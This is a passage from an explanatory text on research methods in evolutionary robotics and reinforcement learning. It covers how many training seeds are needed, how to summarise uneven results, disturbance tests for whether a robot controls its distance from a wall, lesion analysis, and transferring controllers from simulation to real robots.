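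A low value of B doesn't mean that a method is good. If all five maze robots stayed in the first dead end, for example, B would be zero. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variance in performance among task, settings, training seed and evaluation episode, and warns that a method that fails every time varies little between seeds. It therefore repeats the analysis using only each method's best quarter of settings.

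### Three studies of random seeds

Three studies of reinforcement learning showed how much training seeds can affect results. Henderson and colleagues trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and split the runs into two groups. Both groups came from the same source, but a t-test, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the variation within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap between such groups.

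That p-value is probably too small. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a random split would be the most extreme one about 0.8% of the time. A single split also doesn't show how often two groups of runs from the same algorithm appear to differ.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer measured how often statistical tests find a false difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first compared the algorithm DDPG with itself, using five seeds on each side, and found a false difference with p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one version of the algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups from them at random. A test with a 5% error rate should find a false difference in 5% of these comparisons. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, found one slightly more than 5% of the time.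 A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, found one about 10% of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. In a comparison of two versions of DDPG, the average scores over five runs each were 3,523 and 4,905, but a t-test found no significant difference. If the true difference were as large as the measured one, a test with five runs per version would miss it 51% of the time, and one with ten runs per version would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

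Pilot runs help researchers choose the number of seeds, but a pilot of only five runs tends to underestimate the variation between runs. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, an unlucky pilot would lead a researcher to plan for 7 runs when the comparison needed 17.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play per run. They then drew smaller samples from the results to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported. For the median score across games, the usual summary at the time, researchers needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that many believed were enough. The median also had a systematic error with few runs. For one algorithm, its expected value changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a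 third of that algorithm's average improvement over a rival.

The number of runs needed depends strongly on the size of the difference. To detect a difference Δ between two methods whose results have standard deviation σ between runs, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

runs of each method. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% error rate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to further training of existing models by reinforcement learning, works with a standard deviation of 5 points. It calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method and a 2-point gain about 99. For the maze robots, whose standard deviation was 30 points in the nested example, even a 20-point gain needs about 36 runs of each method.

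The number of seeds needed depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, its 95% intervals narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Using more than five seeds helped little on most tasks, but even with ten, the intervals were still around 30% on three tasks, compared with about 5% on two others.

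### Summaries for uneven results

Agarwal and colleagues recommended several alternatives to the mean and median. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one extreme run has less effect on it than on the mean. It needed fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. A performance profile shows the fraction of runs that scored above each possible threshold. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with runs above the target counted as zero.

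Scores from different Atari games need a common scale before anyone can average them. The usual scale sets a random agent's score to 0 and an average human's to 1, so the random agent serves as a null model for every reported result. The choice of null model affects the score. If 0 is the null model's success rate and 1 is perfect success, a maze robot that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.89 against a constant action that succeeds 10% of the time, but only about 0.17 against a random walk that succeeds 88% of the time.

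For the five evolved maze robots, the usual summaries disagree widely:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 62% |
| Interquartile mean | 68% |
| Median | 95% |
| Fraction of runs above 90% | 3 of 5 |

The median does not reflect how badly the two failed runs did, and the interquartile mean is still 27 points away from the nearest robot's score. Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean for results pooled over many tasks, where it averages dozens or hundreds of scores. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to summarise scores across seeds. With five runs on one task, it is better to print all five results. The performance profile comes closest to showing them all, because it falls in two steps, near 10% and near 97%.

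Agarwal and colleagues used a stratified bootstrap to put an interval around a summary of several tasks. This method draws a new sample of runs for each task from that task's own results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. With 26 games, the intervals were good from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The advice to avoid the bootstrap below 20 runs concerned a single task, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

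The choice of video raises the same problem. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a vision-language model watches trained agents and judges their behaviour. The paper trains ten seeds in most environments and uses video of the agent whose average score is closest to the median. It usually measures that average over 1,000 episodes per seed, so trial noise hardly affects the choice. This method avoids showing only the best seed, but for the five maze robots the median run succeeds 95% of the time, and its video would not show that two of the five runs failed.

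### Six agents in a field

In *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) show how to test a claim across independently trained agents. They used a four-wheeled robot on a lawn at the University of Sussex. Before desert ants start to forage, they make short exploratory trips around the nest, known as learning walks, which grow longer and straighter with experience. The robot's controller, which was designed by hand, not evolved, compares two estimates of the direction to the nest, one from the robot's own movements and one from remembered views. When the estimates disagree, the robot circles near the nest and stops to look around. As the robot learns, the estimates come to agree and it travels farther.

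Misiek and colleagues trained six agents on the same robot, each starting without visual memories. The agents made 44 learning walks and 54 attempts to find the nest by sight. Successive walks by one agent share the same memories, so they aren't independent. The researchers therefore fitted one line per agent to show how each measure changed with experience, and tested whether the average of the six slopes differed from zero. They also corrected for testing several measures at once.

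The greatest distance from the nest rose from 4.2 m on the first walk to 15.2 m from the fifth walk onwards, an average increase of 2.45 m per stage of experience (t = 16.2, 95% interval about 2.1 to 2.8 m). The walks also took 8.4 seconds longer per stage (95% interval about 0.6 to 16 seconds). Six agents were more than enough to detect the increase in distance, but barely enough to detect the increase in duration.

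Another analysis in the same study instead counts each walk as a separate observation. After 44 returns to the nest by movement alone, the robot's search positions were off-centre by about 1 m on average (p = 0.001). If walks by the same agent or on the same afternoon share a cause of error, that p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

Each learning walk began in a random direction, but every attempt to find the nest by sight began 12 m south-east of it. From there, the centre of the robot's search moved from 13.9 m from the nest on the first test to 1.8 m in later ones. A robot that always drove north-west would also get close to the nest from that starting point. This would not explain why experienced agents then searched a tight area around the nest, but releasing them from several directions would have ruled it out more directly.

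The six agents had the same hand-written rules, body and lawn, and were tested on two cloudy days. The results are good evidence that these rules produce the same pattern when learning starts afresh. Equivalent evidence for an evolved controller would require six separate evolutionary runs.

### When one good run is enough

One successful run is enough to support a claim that a solution exists. A single network with eight weights that reliably balances CartPole's pole shows that eight weights can be enough, no matter how many other networks failed. Similarly, one evolved robot can show that a particular body and set of sensors are sufficient for following walls. Because of the winner's curse, fresh trials still have to confirm that it works.

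The number of runs still matters to someone planning a search for such a robot. If each run has a chance r of finding the strategy, the chance that at least one of S runs finds it is 1 − (1 − r)ˢ. If three of five runs succeed, the true rate could be as low as 23%. At that rate, the search would need 12 runs for a 95% chance of finding the strategy at least once.

It is harder to show that a strategy is impossible than to show that it is possible. If ten runs produce no wall-follower, the 95% Wilson interval for the method's success rate still extends to 28%. The strategy may be impossible for that robot, or the method may find it in one run out of four and have been unlucky in these ten.

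## Testing whether the boundary is being controlled

A robot that reaches the exit in 990 of 1,000 fresh trials is reliable, but it may still be sliding along the wall without using its sensors. Further trials would only give a more precise estimate of its success rate. To find out whether the robot holds its distance from the wall, an experimenter has to change the distance and see whether the robot restores it.

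Watching behavior closely can fail to reveal what is being controlled, so it can't replace a test. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video in which two pens pull on opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. The person holding the left-hand pen had been told to keep the knot over a dot, which meant countering every movement of the other pen. None of the roughly 100 viewers in the first study worked this out. In an online study, 26 of 203 people new to the video got it right. Wrong guesses included drawing a horse and copying the other person. In a third study, 5 of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot found the answer, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen.

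Few of the online viewers found the correct answer themselves, but 68% rated it as highly believable after reading it. Someone who hears that a robot is following a wall may likewise find the description convincing without any evidence.

### The test for the controlled variable

The test for the controlled variable comes from perceptual control theory, which William Powers developed to explain behaviour as a way of keeping sensed quantities near preferred values. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) illustrates the test with a beaver that might be building its dam to stop the noise of running water. An experimenter could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker nearby. If the noise reaching the beaver rises and stays high, the beaver isn't controlling it. If the beaver piles material round the loudspeaker until the noise stops, it may well be controlling the noise.

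For a robot that seems to keep 10 cm from a wall, the procedure is:

1. Guess the variable, here the distance from the wall.
2. Disturb it, for instance by pushing the robot 5 cm away from the wall.
3. Predict the distance a few seconds later if nothing opposed the push. A robot driving parallel to the wall would still be 15 cm away.
4. Compare the prediction with the measured distance.
5. If the robot has returned to about 10 cm, block its sensing of the wall and push it again.

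The last step is necessary because passive contact with the wall can also bring a robot back after a push, even when its sensors are covered. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, therefore requires the experimenter to confirm that the system cannot control the variable without sensing it.

A simulation makes the comparison in step 4 easy. The experimenter runs the same trial twice with the same evaluation seed and pushes the robot in only one of them. With an open-loop controller, the two robots stay 5 cm apart until something else intervenes. With a wall-follower, the gap between them closes. A convenient measure is the fraction of the disturbance that the robot removes:

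compensation = 1 − (measured change / predicted change)

If a pushed robot ends up 0.5 cm from its old distance instead of 5 cm, it has compensated for 90% of the push. In Powers's equations, a steady disturbance has only 1/(1 + G) of the effect it would have without control, where G is the size of the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the loop opposes an error. He estimated a G of at least 30 for practised people using a handle to hold a cursor still, which leaves at most about 3% of the effect.

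Moving the wall steadily can distinguish two kinds of wall-follower that respond identically to a single push. Suppose the wall moves outwards at 5 cm per second. After 10 seconds, a robot that drives straight on is 50 cm too far away. The critically damped robot of the linear model settles into a steady lag of b/(va) times the wall's speed, or 10 cm, so its compensation is 80%. It lags because it must point slightly outwards to keep up, while its damping term steers it back towards parallel with the wall. If the damping is instead based on the change between successive distance readings, the lag disappears, because the damping term is zero when the distance is constant.

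Marken also stresses that the test applies to one individual at a time, so robots from five evolutionary runs each need their own test.

### Choosing among candidate variables

In one of Powers's experiments, a person used a single handle to move four cursors on a screen. The handle moved the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other, while a computer added a separate random disturbance to each. The person chose one cursor and held it steady. Powers then compared each cursor's variance with what he would expect if the handle movements and that cursor's disturbance were unrelated. The chosen cursor varied far less than expected, while the others varied about as much as expected over long runs. The person lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered with cardboard, but covering any of the others had no effect.

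The correlations in these experiments show that the sensor reading that best predicts the steering may not be the important one. Handle movements normally had a correlation above 0.99 in magnitude with the disturbance, which the person couldn't see, but below 0.1 with the controlled cursor, the only thing that could guide the hand. Good control removes most of the variation in the sensed quantity, leaving little to correlate with anything. A robot's wall sensor could look irrelevant for the same reason.

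Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable* turns this test into a game. One mouse moves three characters at once, and a computer identifies the one the player is steering by picking the character whose movements correlate least with the disturbance to it.

The same approach can distinguish a robot that follows the left-hand wall from one that keeps to the middle of the corridor. Suppose both walls move slowly in and out, independently and by the same typical amount. The table gives the variance of each candidate variable under perfect control, relative to its variance for a robot that drives straight.

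| Robot | Distance from left wall | Distance from right wall | Distance from midline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the left wall | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Keeps to the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ignores both walls | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The left-wall follower doubles the variance of its distance from the right-hand wall, because its own movements add to that wall's. The robot in the middle stays exactly midway between the walls, which halves the variance of its distance from each wall, though it controls neither distance. An experimenter who measured only the left-hand distance would mistake it for a rather poor wall-follower.

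### What the rival explanations predict

Pushing the robot is one of several useful interventions, but none rules out every alternative. The table shows what to expect from a wall-follower that steers by its current readings and from three of the alternatives described earlier. The coincidental controller turns left whenever there is a wall ahead, in a maze where every bend goes left. The passive robot has a slight constant turn towards the wall.

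| Intervention | Feedback control of distance | Memorised actions | Coincidental dependence | Passive wall contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the robot away from the wall | Returns to its old distance | Runs the same course, shifted sideways | Drives on until it meets a wall ahead | Drifts back until it touches the wall |
| Move the wall outwards mid-trial | Follows the wall out | No reaction | No reaction to a side wall | Drifts out until it touches the wall |
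| Replay recorded actions with new noise | Does worse than the live robot | Does as well as the live robot | Does worse if the turns come at the wrong moments | Does about as well as the live robot |
| Replay recorded sensor readings, then push | Fails to return | Same as with live readings | Turns at the recorded moments, wherever it is | Drifts back until it touches the wall |
| Cut the side sensor | Loses its distance | No change | No change | No change |
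| Darken the wall | Moves closer if it senses reflected light | No change | Turns later if it senses reflected light | No change |
| Reset the memory | Little or no change | Restarts the sequence or loses its place | Little or no change | No change |

Luck has no column because it makes no particular prediction about disturbances. Fresh trials expose it more cheaply.

Pushing the robot and moving the wall both change the distance between them, but they are different tests if the robot receives its own coordinates, as the blind navigation agents did. Such a robot could return to a stored path after a push without any information about the wall, but it wouldn't react if the wall moved. An experimenter who can only push the robot therefore can't rule out that it is controlling its position in the room rather than its distance from the wall.

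Replaying a robot's recorded actions can test for feedback only if the replay has new noise or a slightly different start. Without these changes, a noiseless simulator reproduces the original run exactly, even if feedback generated every action. With them, the recording can't correct the resulting errors, so the difference between its success rate and the live robot's shows how much feedback contributed to success in those conditions. If there is no difference, the task may be too easy to reveal whether the robot uses feedback.

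Replaying sensor readings breaks the loop at the controller's input. The controller receives the wall readings from an earlier, undisturbed run while the experimenter pushes the robot 5 cm away from the wall. A wall-follower then stays 5 cm too far out, because its readings still indicate 10 cm. The push is again essential, because without it the recorded readings match the live ones and even a perfect wall-follower behaves normally.

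Replaying recorded readings is usually a better test than cutting the sensor. A dead infrared sensor reads zero, which normally means that no wall is near, so a wall-follower may steer straight into the wall. The crash shows that the sensor affects the steering, but a controller can depend on a sensor for incidental reasons, as the walking controllers trained with SAC did. Replayed readings stay within the range that the controller received during evolution. Replaying them for one sensor at a time can also help to show which sensor closes the loop.

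If a network steps through a stored sequence, resetting its memory makes the robot repeat its opening moves in the middle of the maze. But failure after a reset doesn't prove that a controller is open-loop. The blind agents needed memory to detect collisions, so a reset would interrupt their feedback too. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can wait a few steps after the reset and then push the robot. A robot that uses memory only to compare recent readings should by then correct the push normally.

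### Controlling distance or a sensor reading

In perceptual control theory, a system controls what it senses. A robot can therefore hold its distance from a wall steady only if some sensor reading changes reliably with that distance. If the wall's reflectance changes, the same reading no longer corresponds to the same distance.

An infrared proximity sensor emits light and measures how much comes back. Suppose its reading is

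r = kρ/d²

where d is the distance, ρ is the fraction of light that the wall reflects, and k is a constant. A robot that holds r at a fixed value R keeps a distance of

d = √(kρ/R)

If the robot runs 10 cm from a white wall that reflects 80% of the light, it will run only 5 cm from a dark grey wall that reflects 20%. The sensor reading drops to a quarter when the robot reaches the dark section, then returns to its original value as the robot moves closer. The robot therefore passes the test for control of the reading but fails the test for control of distance, which has halved.

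A dark panel in the middle of a long white wall is a simple and powerful test of whether a robot is controlling its sensor reading. A robot that is doing so moves 5 cm closer to the wall at the panel and moves back out beyond it. A robot that follows a memorised course or slides along the wall passes the panel without reacting. The first robot's deviation is better evidence of feedback than a perfectly straight path would be.

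Some robots could hold the true distance despite the paint. Two sensors that face the wall, one mounted 3 cm behind the other, give readings in the ratio ((d + 3)/d)², with d in centimetres. The reflectance cancels out, so a network that steered by this ratio would stay at 10 cm beside both sections. It is hard to tell from the robot's hardware whether its network has evolved to use the ratio, but one pass along the panel would show it.

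For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. If every wall in the building is white, the robot can hold its distance steady well enough by holding its reading steady. It matters when someone predicts the robot's behaviour beside a different wall, because a robot with a radius of 6 cm that controls its reading would scrape along the dark section.

### Two visual strategies that noise separates

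Govoni and Romanczuk (2025), in *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, used interventions to examine strategies that reach their goal about equally well. The task and eight-ray vision were much the same as in their later study of agents sharing a room, but here each agent was alone. It had no memory, and its vision gave no distances. A network with fewer than 300 parameters converted its view into a single number that set both turning and speed.

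Two main strategies evolved under identical settings. Some agents walked in straight legs joined by sharp turns, while others looped and spun as they drifted towards the patch. Govoni and Romanczuk separated the two groups partly by how long an agent kept to its initial heading. When they added noise to the visual angles, the straight-walking agents no longer navigated reliably, but the looping agents still did. The evidence is a figure that covers only a few networks, so it is uncertain how large or general the difference is.

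The looping agents were robust to noise even though they relied on what they saw, which was their only information about where the patch was. Their continual turning gave them views in many directions, so an error in one view had less effect on the overall drift. The other agents relied on a few decisive turns, each tied to a particular view. Noise also had no effect on Raffin and colleagues' fixed rhythm, but only because that controller used no sensors. An experimenter who sees no effect from noise should therefore remove or replace the signal completely before concluding that the controller doesn't use it.

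The agents made their sharp turns along curved lines across the floor. In further interventions, Govoni and Romanczuk found that these lines shifted when they changed the field of view, the agent's speed or the position of one corner of the room. They then calculated where two rays would hit two neighbouring corners at the same moment, and the results reproduced the curves. This is good evidence that the agents turned when they saw two corners in a particular arrangement. It identifies a cue for turning rather than a quantity that the agents held steady, so it would be wrong to call the behaviour wall-following, even though it depends entirely on the walls.

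### Lesions and dynamical analysis

Passing the test shows what a controller holds steady but little about how it does so. In another of Powers's experiments, the same handle movement shifted the cursor up to three times as far near the edges of the screen as at the centre. People adjusted their handle movements to match, and the cursor stayed about as steady as before. The relation between disturbance and response therefore reflected the apparatus rather than the person. Similarly, two quite different networks will take nearly the same path round a bend if both keep a steady distance from the wall, so an experimenter has to examine the networks themselves to find out how they do it.

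One way to test this is to cut connections in an agent's network and see which abilities disappear. Borrett, Jin and Kwan (2005) did this with simulated Khepera robots in *Evolutionary autonomous agents and the nature of apraxia*. The robots were a model of patients who can make a movement spontaneously but not on command. Each robot had eight light sensors, sensors for wheel rotation and a network of five fully connected neurons. In a dark arena 1 m square, the robots first had to drive to a series of steady lights, and then to a place where a light had flashed for one second.

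A robot can steer towards a steady light using feedback from the light. If the light only flashes, the robot has to continue without that signal, so it needs some record of direction and distance. Borrett and colleagues cut one connection at a time in successful robots. In five of them, a single cut stopped the robot from driving to the flash but not to steady lights. These robots had driven to the light in both cases before the cut, but the cuts showed that their networks did not handle the two tasks in exactly the same way.

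The researchers also measured each neuron's activity over time. After the cut, slow fluctuations became weaker relative to fast ones. The Hurst exponent, which measures how strongly fluctuations persist, fell on average from about 1.10 to 0.83, and the fall was statistically significant in 24 of the 25 neurons. Borrett and colleagues connect this loss of slow activity with the lost ability to reach the flash.

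That interpretation goes somewhat further than the evidence. The researchers chose the five robots because a cut had this selective effect, so the results can't show how common such robots are. Reaching the flash was also harder and evolved later, so any general weakening of a network might remove that ability first. A second lesion that spared movement to the flash but removed movement to steady lights would make separate mechanisms more likely. The change in neural activity may also partly result from the changed behaviour, since in the published example the damaged robot stayed where it was after the flash.

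For a maze robot, the experimenter could cut each connection in turn and repeat the push test. The most interesting connections would be those whose loss prevents the robot from returning after a push but leaves its speed and straight driving intact. Removing whole neurons may disrupt too much in a small network. Borrett and colleagues avoided it because it often left the robot with gross movement problems.

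If a controller has no memory, its steering can be mapped without any lesions. The experimenter places the robot at many distances and headings, and records how fast it turns in each position. The slopes of this map give the gains of the linear model. If moving the robot from 10 cm to 15 cm changes its turning rate from zero to 0.1 radians per second towards the wall, then

a ≈ 0.1 / 0.05 = 2

A gain of zero would mean that the robot doesn't control its distance.

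This map isn't enough for a network with memory, because the same position can lead to different turns depending on what happened before. The analysis then has to track both the network's internal state and the body's movement. Randall Beer did this in 2003 for an evolved agent that moves sideways beneath falling objects, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. The agent scans each object from side to side before it settles underneath or moves away. By switching one shape for the other during the fall, Beer could test when the agent committed to a response. The commitment built up through the interaction between agent and object, so neither the network alone nor a single sensor reading would explain it. A wall-follower that weaves as it moves may need the same analysis, because its weaving determines much of what it senses.

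### A criterion based on the effects of actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a different way to recognise purposeful systems. It defines an agent as a system that would have adapted its policy if its actions had influenced the world in some other way. This criterion can give a different answer from the disturbance test, although it sounds like a test for feedback.

A controller might evolve to run a fixed sequence of three steps forward, a left turn and five more steps. If the experimenter had swapped the wires to the two wheels before evolution began, the command for a left turn would have turned the robot right, and selection would have favoured a sequence with the opposite command. The fixed sequence therefore meets the criterion, because the policy would have been different if its actions had had different effects. Yet if someone pushes the finished robot 5 cm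 sideways, it continues on the shifted course without correcting.

A defender of the criterion could reply that the finished controller has to adapt. Swapping the wires after evolution tests this. The fixed sequence then turns the wrong way at the bend and hits the wall. But an ordinary wall-follower also fails. The swap reverses the sign of both its gains, so every correction makes the error larger, and it cannot change them back. Only a controller that can relearn the effects of its commands would pass.

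So the criterion doesn't separate these two controllers. Both pass if evolution counts as the process that adapts, and both fail if only the finished controller counts. The disturbance test separates them, because the wall-follower corrects for a push and the fixed sequence doesn't.

The criterion still helps answer a different question, whether a behaviour exists because of its effects. A network drawn at random, without selection, might reach the exit by following a wall. It fails the criterion even if it passes the disturbance test perfectly, because its weights would have been the same with the wires swapped. To apply the criterion, an experimenter can repeat evolution with the wires swapped, using several training seeds, and see whether the commands reverse.

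### Where the disturbance test can mislead

Many controllers combine feedback with memory. A robot might use feedback to hold its distance from the wall along every corridor but take a memorised turn at the third junction. If the experimenter pushes it only in the corridors, it will appear to use feedback throughout. An experimenter who pushed it at many points along the route, and reported how much it compensated at each, would see where it stops using feedback.

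A harder problem is that several variables may change together. In *Just Following Instructions*, Marken describes a person adjusting the size of a disk on a screen. While the surrounding disks stay constant, the person seems to be controlling the size of the target disk. Varying the surrounding disks shows that the person is controlling the relation between the target and its surroundings. A corridor of constant width creates the same confusion, because a push changes the robot's distances from the left wall, the right wall and the midline by the same amount. Until someone moves one wall, the robot's return could equally be explained by control of any of these distances.

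An obvious reaction to a disturbance doesn't establish which variable is being controlled. Marken points out that a thermostat's furnace responds when someone warms the air near its sensor, but a device that controlled humidity could respond as well. The conclusion that a robot controls its distance from a wall therefore always depends on which alternatives the experimenter has tested. It becomes fairly secure once the distance has stayed at its set value through changes in corridor width, wall reflectance and the robot's position.

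A disturbance that is too large can make control look absent. If a robot's sensors reach 50 cm, a 60 cm push takes it out of range and it may never return, even though it might have compensated almost completely for a 5 cm push. A push can also be too small. If the robot normally wanders by 1 cm, the effect of a 1 cm push is hard to distinguish from that wandering. A series of increasing pushes, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 cm, shows the range over which the control works.

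Disturbances can also be too fast. Powers smoothed his random disturbances so that they contained little above 0.2 cycles per second, slow enough for a person's hand to follow. The robot of the linear model needs slower ones. If the wall moves in and out as a sine wave with angular frequency ω, in radians per second, the variation in the robot's distance, as a fraction of the wall's own movement, is

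ω√(ω² + 4) / (1 + ω²)

for the critically damped example. With one cycle per minute, this is 21%, so the robot removes most of the disturbance. With one cycle every six seconds, it is 113%. The robot's late corrections now make the distance vary more than if it had ignored the wall and driven straight on. The crossover is at about nine seconds per cycle, and an experimenter who used only faster movements would wrongly conclude that this robot doesn't control its distance from the wall.

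## How far a strategy carries beyond its training conditions

A wall-follower can pass every disturbance test in the maze where it evolved and still fail in another maze with wider corridors, darker walls or a more slippery floor. Researchers call a controller robust if it copes with such changes, but the word means little until they state which changes and how large. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well in new contexts close to those used for evaluation, and distinguish it from broader generalisation. Others can check such a claim only if researchers give numerical limits for "close", for example at least 95% success in corridors 80 to 120 cm wide, at speeds up to 0.5 m/s.

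The claim should also state whether the rate holds everywhere in the range or only on average, because an average can hide corridor widths at which the robot always fails. A robot may also tolerate each of two changes separately but fail when they are combined, and testing one change at a time would not reveal that failure. The critically damped robot of the linear model is stable at 0.5 m/s with a half-second steering delay, and it is stable but overshoots at 2 m/s with no delay. At 2 m/s with a half-second delay it is unstable, because the longest delay it can tolerate at that speed is about 0.36 seconds.

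### Simulations that leave most things out

For many evolved controllers, the largest change in conditions comes when experimenters move them from a simulator to a physical robot. Roboticists call the resulting drop in performance the reality gap. Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that, to avoid this drop, a simulator has to be accurate only about the features that a controller uses.

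In what Jakobi called a minimal simulation, the designer roughly models a few features of the robot and its surroundings, such as how the wheels respond to commands and how the distance sensors respond to a straight wall. Every other detail the program needs to run gets a new random value in each trial. A controller that relies on one of those details will do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection over many trials favours controllers that ignore them. The designer also varies the modelled features slightly, so that a successful controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

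The variation has to come between trials, because noise that is always present is another incidental detail a brittle controller can depend on. In earlier experiments, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey gave every trial more noise than the real robot produced. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, and they scored well in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. On its way to the junction, the robot passed a light on its left or right, and it then had to turn to that side. The simulator contained no junction. It modelled a straight, endless corridor, and when the virtual robot had gone far enough, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. In the real maze there would have been an opening behind the robot, whereas the simulator had a continuous wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from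 that stretch of wall unreliable, with high values in some trials, low values in others and random ones in the rest. He varied several other details between trials:

| Detail | Range |
|---|---|
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Starting heading | Within 22.5 degrees of straight ahead |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Constant error added to wheel speed | Up to 1 cm/s either way |

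This table also gives the range over which the controller should be robust. The last row alone rules out a memorised route, because a difference of 1 cm/s between the wheels turns a Khepera by about 11 degrees every second.

Evolution in simulation took about four hours. The same trials would have taken 17 months on a robot. Jakobi then tested one typical controller on a real Khepera, and it succeeded in all 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, outside the simulated range. Twenty successes at that width can't rule out a true success rate as low as 83%, so the evidence that the strategy works beyond its training range is weaker than the 60 successes suggest. The robot's paths were loosest in the widest corridor, which was 23 cm across. In the middle of that corridor, a Khepera is nearly 9 cm from either wall, and its sensors reach only about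 8 cm.

In a second experiment, a camera robot hanging from a gantry had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different frequencies. A controller evolved in a minimal simulation succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers evolved earlier on the gantry itself were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under the flashing lamps, which were not present during their evolution.

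The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jakobi also had to change the type of network after the original type failed to become reliable in his simulation. All 200 trials began from the four starting positions used in the simulation, so they are good evidence of robustness to lighting but not to new starting positions.

Too much variation can also prevent any good controller from evolving. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object that Jakobi gave no general way to decide which details to vary, or how. They consider this decision particularly hard for legged robots.

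### An evolved wall-follower on a real robot

Jakobi's robots used walls to get along a corridor, but they weren't described as wall-followers. In *Evolving Robust Robot Controllers for Corridor Following Using Genetic Programming*, Wyns, Bonte and Boullart (2010) evolved programs that drove a simulated EyeBot, a small wheeled robot, through winding corridors. Each program could read three distance sensors, facing forwards, left and right. The fitness function rewarded the distance covered and reaching the end in few moves, and penalised collisions. It had no term for wall-following, but nearly all the successful programs followed a wall, usually the left one.

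The experimenters tested the best program from each set-up in five corridors not used in its evolution. In one set-up without noise, each stage of training mixed easier and harder corridors, and the best program completed all five new ones. In another, each stage used corridors of equal difficulty, and the best program completed only three, despite a slightly higher training score (0.909 compared with 0.908). The two scores came from partly different corridors, and neither reliably predicted performance elsewhere.

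Wyns and colleagues concluded that sensor noise improved the results, but their figures are less clear. With noise and a higher penalty for collisions, the best program from the mixed set-up completed only two of the five new corridors. Another program completed all five with noise, but it had evolved for longer and through a more gradual series of corridors. Each set-up had only three runs, so luck could easily explain these differences.

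For the real robot, the experimenters evolved a program with noise in the steering as well as the sensors. It did slightly worse on the robot at first, because the real sensors were unreliable below 10 cm. Within that distance, the reading rose as the robot approached the wall. This reverses the sign of the feedback, since a robot that is too close appears too far away. The program compared its readings with fixed thresholds, the lowest of which was 7.5 cm. A rule triggered by so low a reading may never take effect, and the experimenters raised that threshold to 10 cm by hand. The robot then drove through unfamiliar corridors with slightly more collisions than in simulation, though they don't report how many trials they ran.

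The robot still got through when some of the right-hand walls were removed. This test is useful because a robot that kept to the middle of the corridor would tend to turn into the gaps.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Mouret and colleagues accept that a simulator will contain errors and try to learn where they are. They worked with a four-legged robot whose joints moved in a fixed rhythm set by two numbers. The best controllers from ten runs of evolution in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm in 10 seconds there, but only 411 mm on the real robot. Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map the whole range of controllers, using 5,500 trials on the robot and as many in simulation. Some controllers walked well only in simulation, but many covered more than 900 mm in both.

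The transferability approach directs evolution towards controllers that work in both simulation and reality. Each controller gets a score for its fitness in simulation and a prediction of how closely its simulated movement will match its real movement. Every 20 generations, the experimenters take the controller that differs most from the others, try it on the real robot, and use the result to improve the predictions. At the end, they choose the fittest controller whose predicted match is good enough.

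With about ten real trials per run, this method produced controllers that walked about equally far in simulation and reality. They also walked farther on the real robot than controllers from any other method tested, including one that evolved them directly on the robot, but the method missed the best possible gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm. Mouret and colleagues report similar results for a task modelled on Jakobi's T-maze.

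Like Raffin and colleagues' fixed rhythm, these walking controllers used no sensing of the ground, so successful transfer isn't evidence of feedback.

### Sliding along simulated walls

Some simulators have an error that affects how agents use walls. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied camera-guided agents trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. When an agent in Habitat drove into an obstacle, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games. A real robot with bump sensors stops on contact. The agents learned to use sliding to cut corners, and Habitat measured their routes in straight-line steps, some of which passed through walls.

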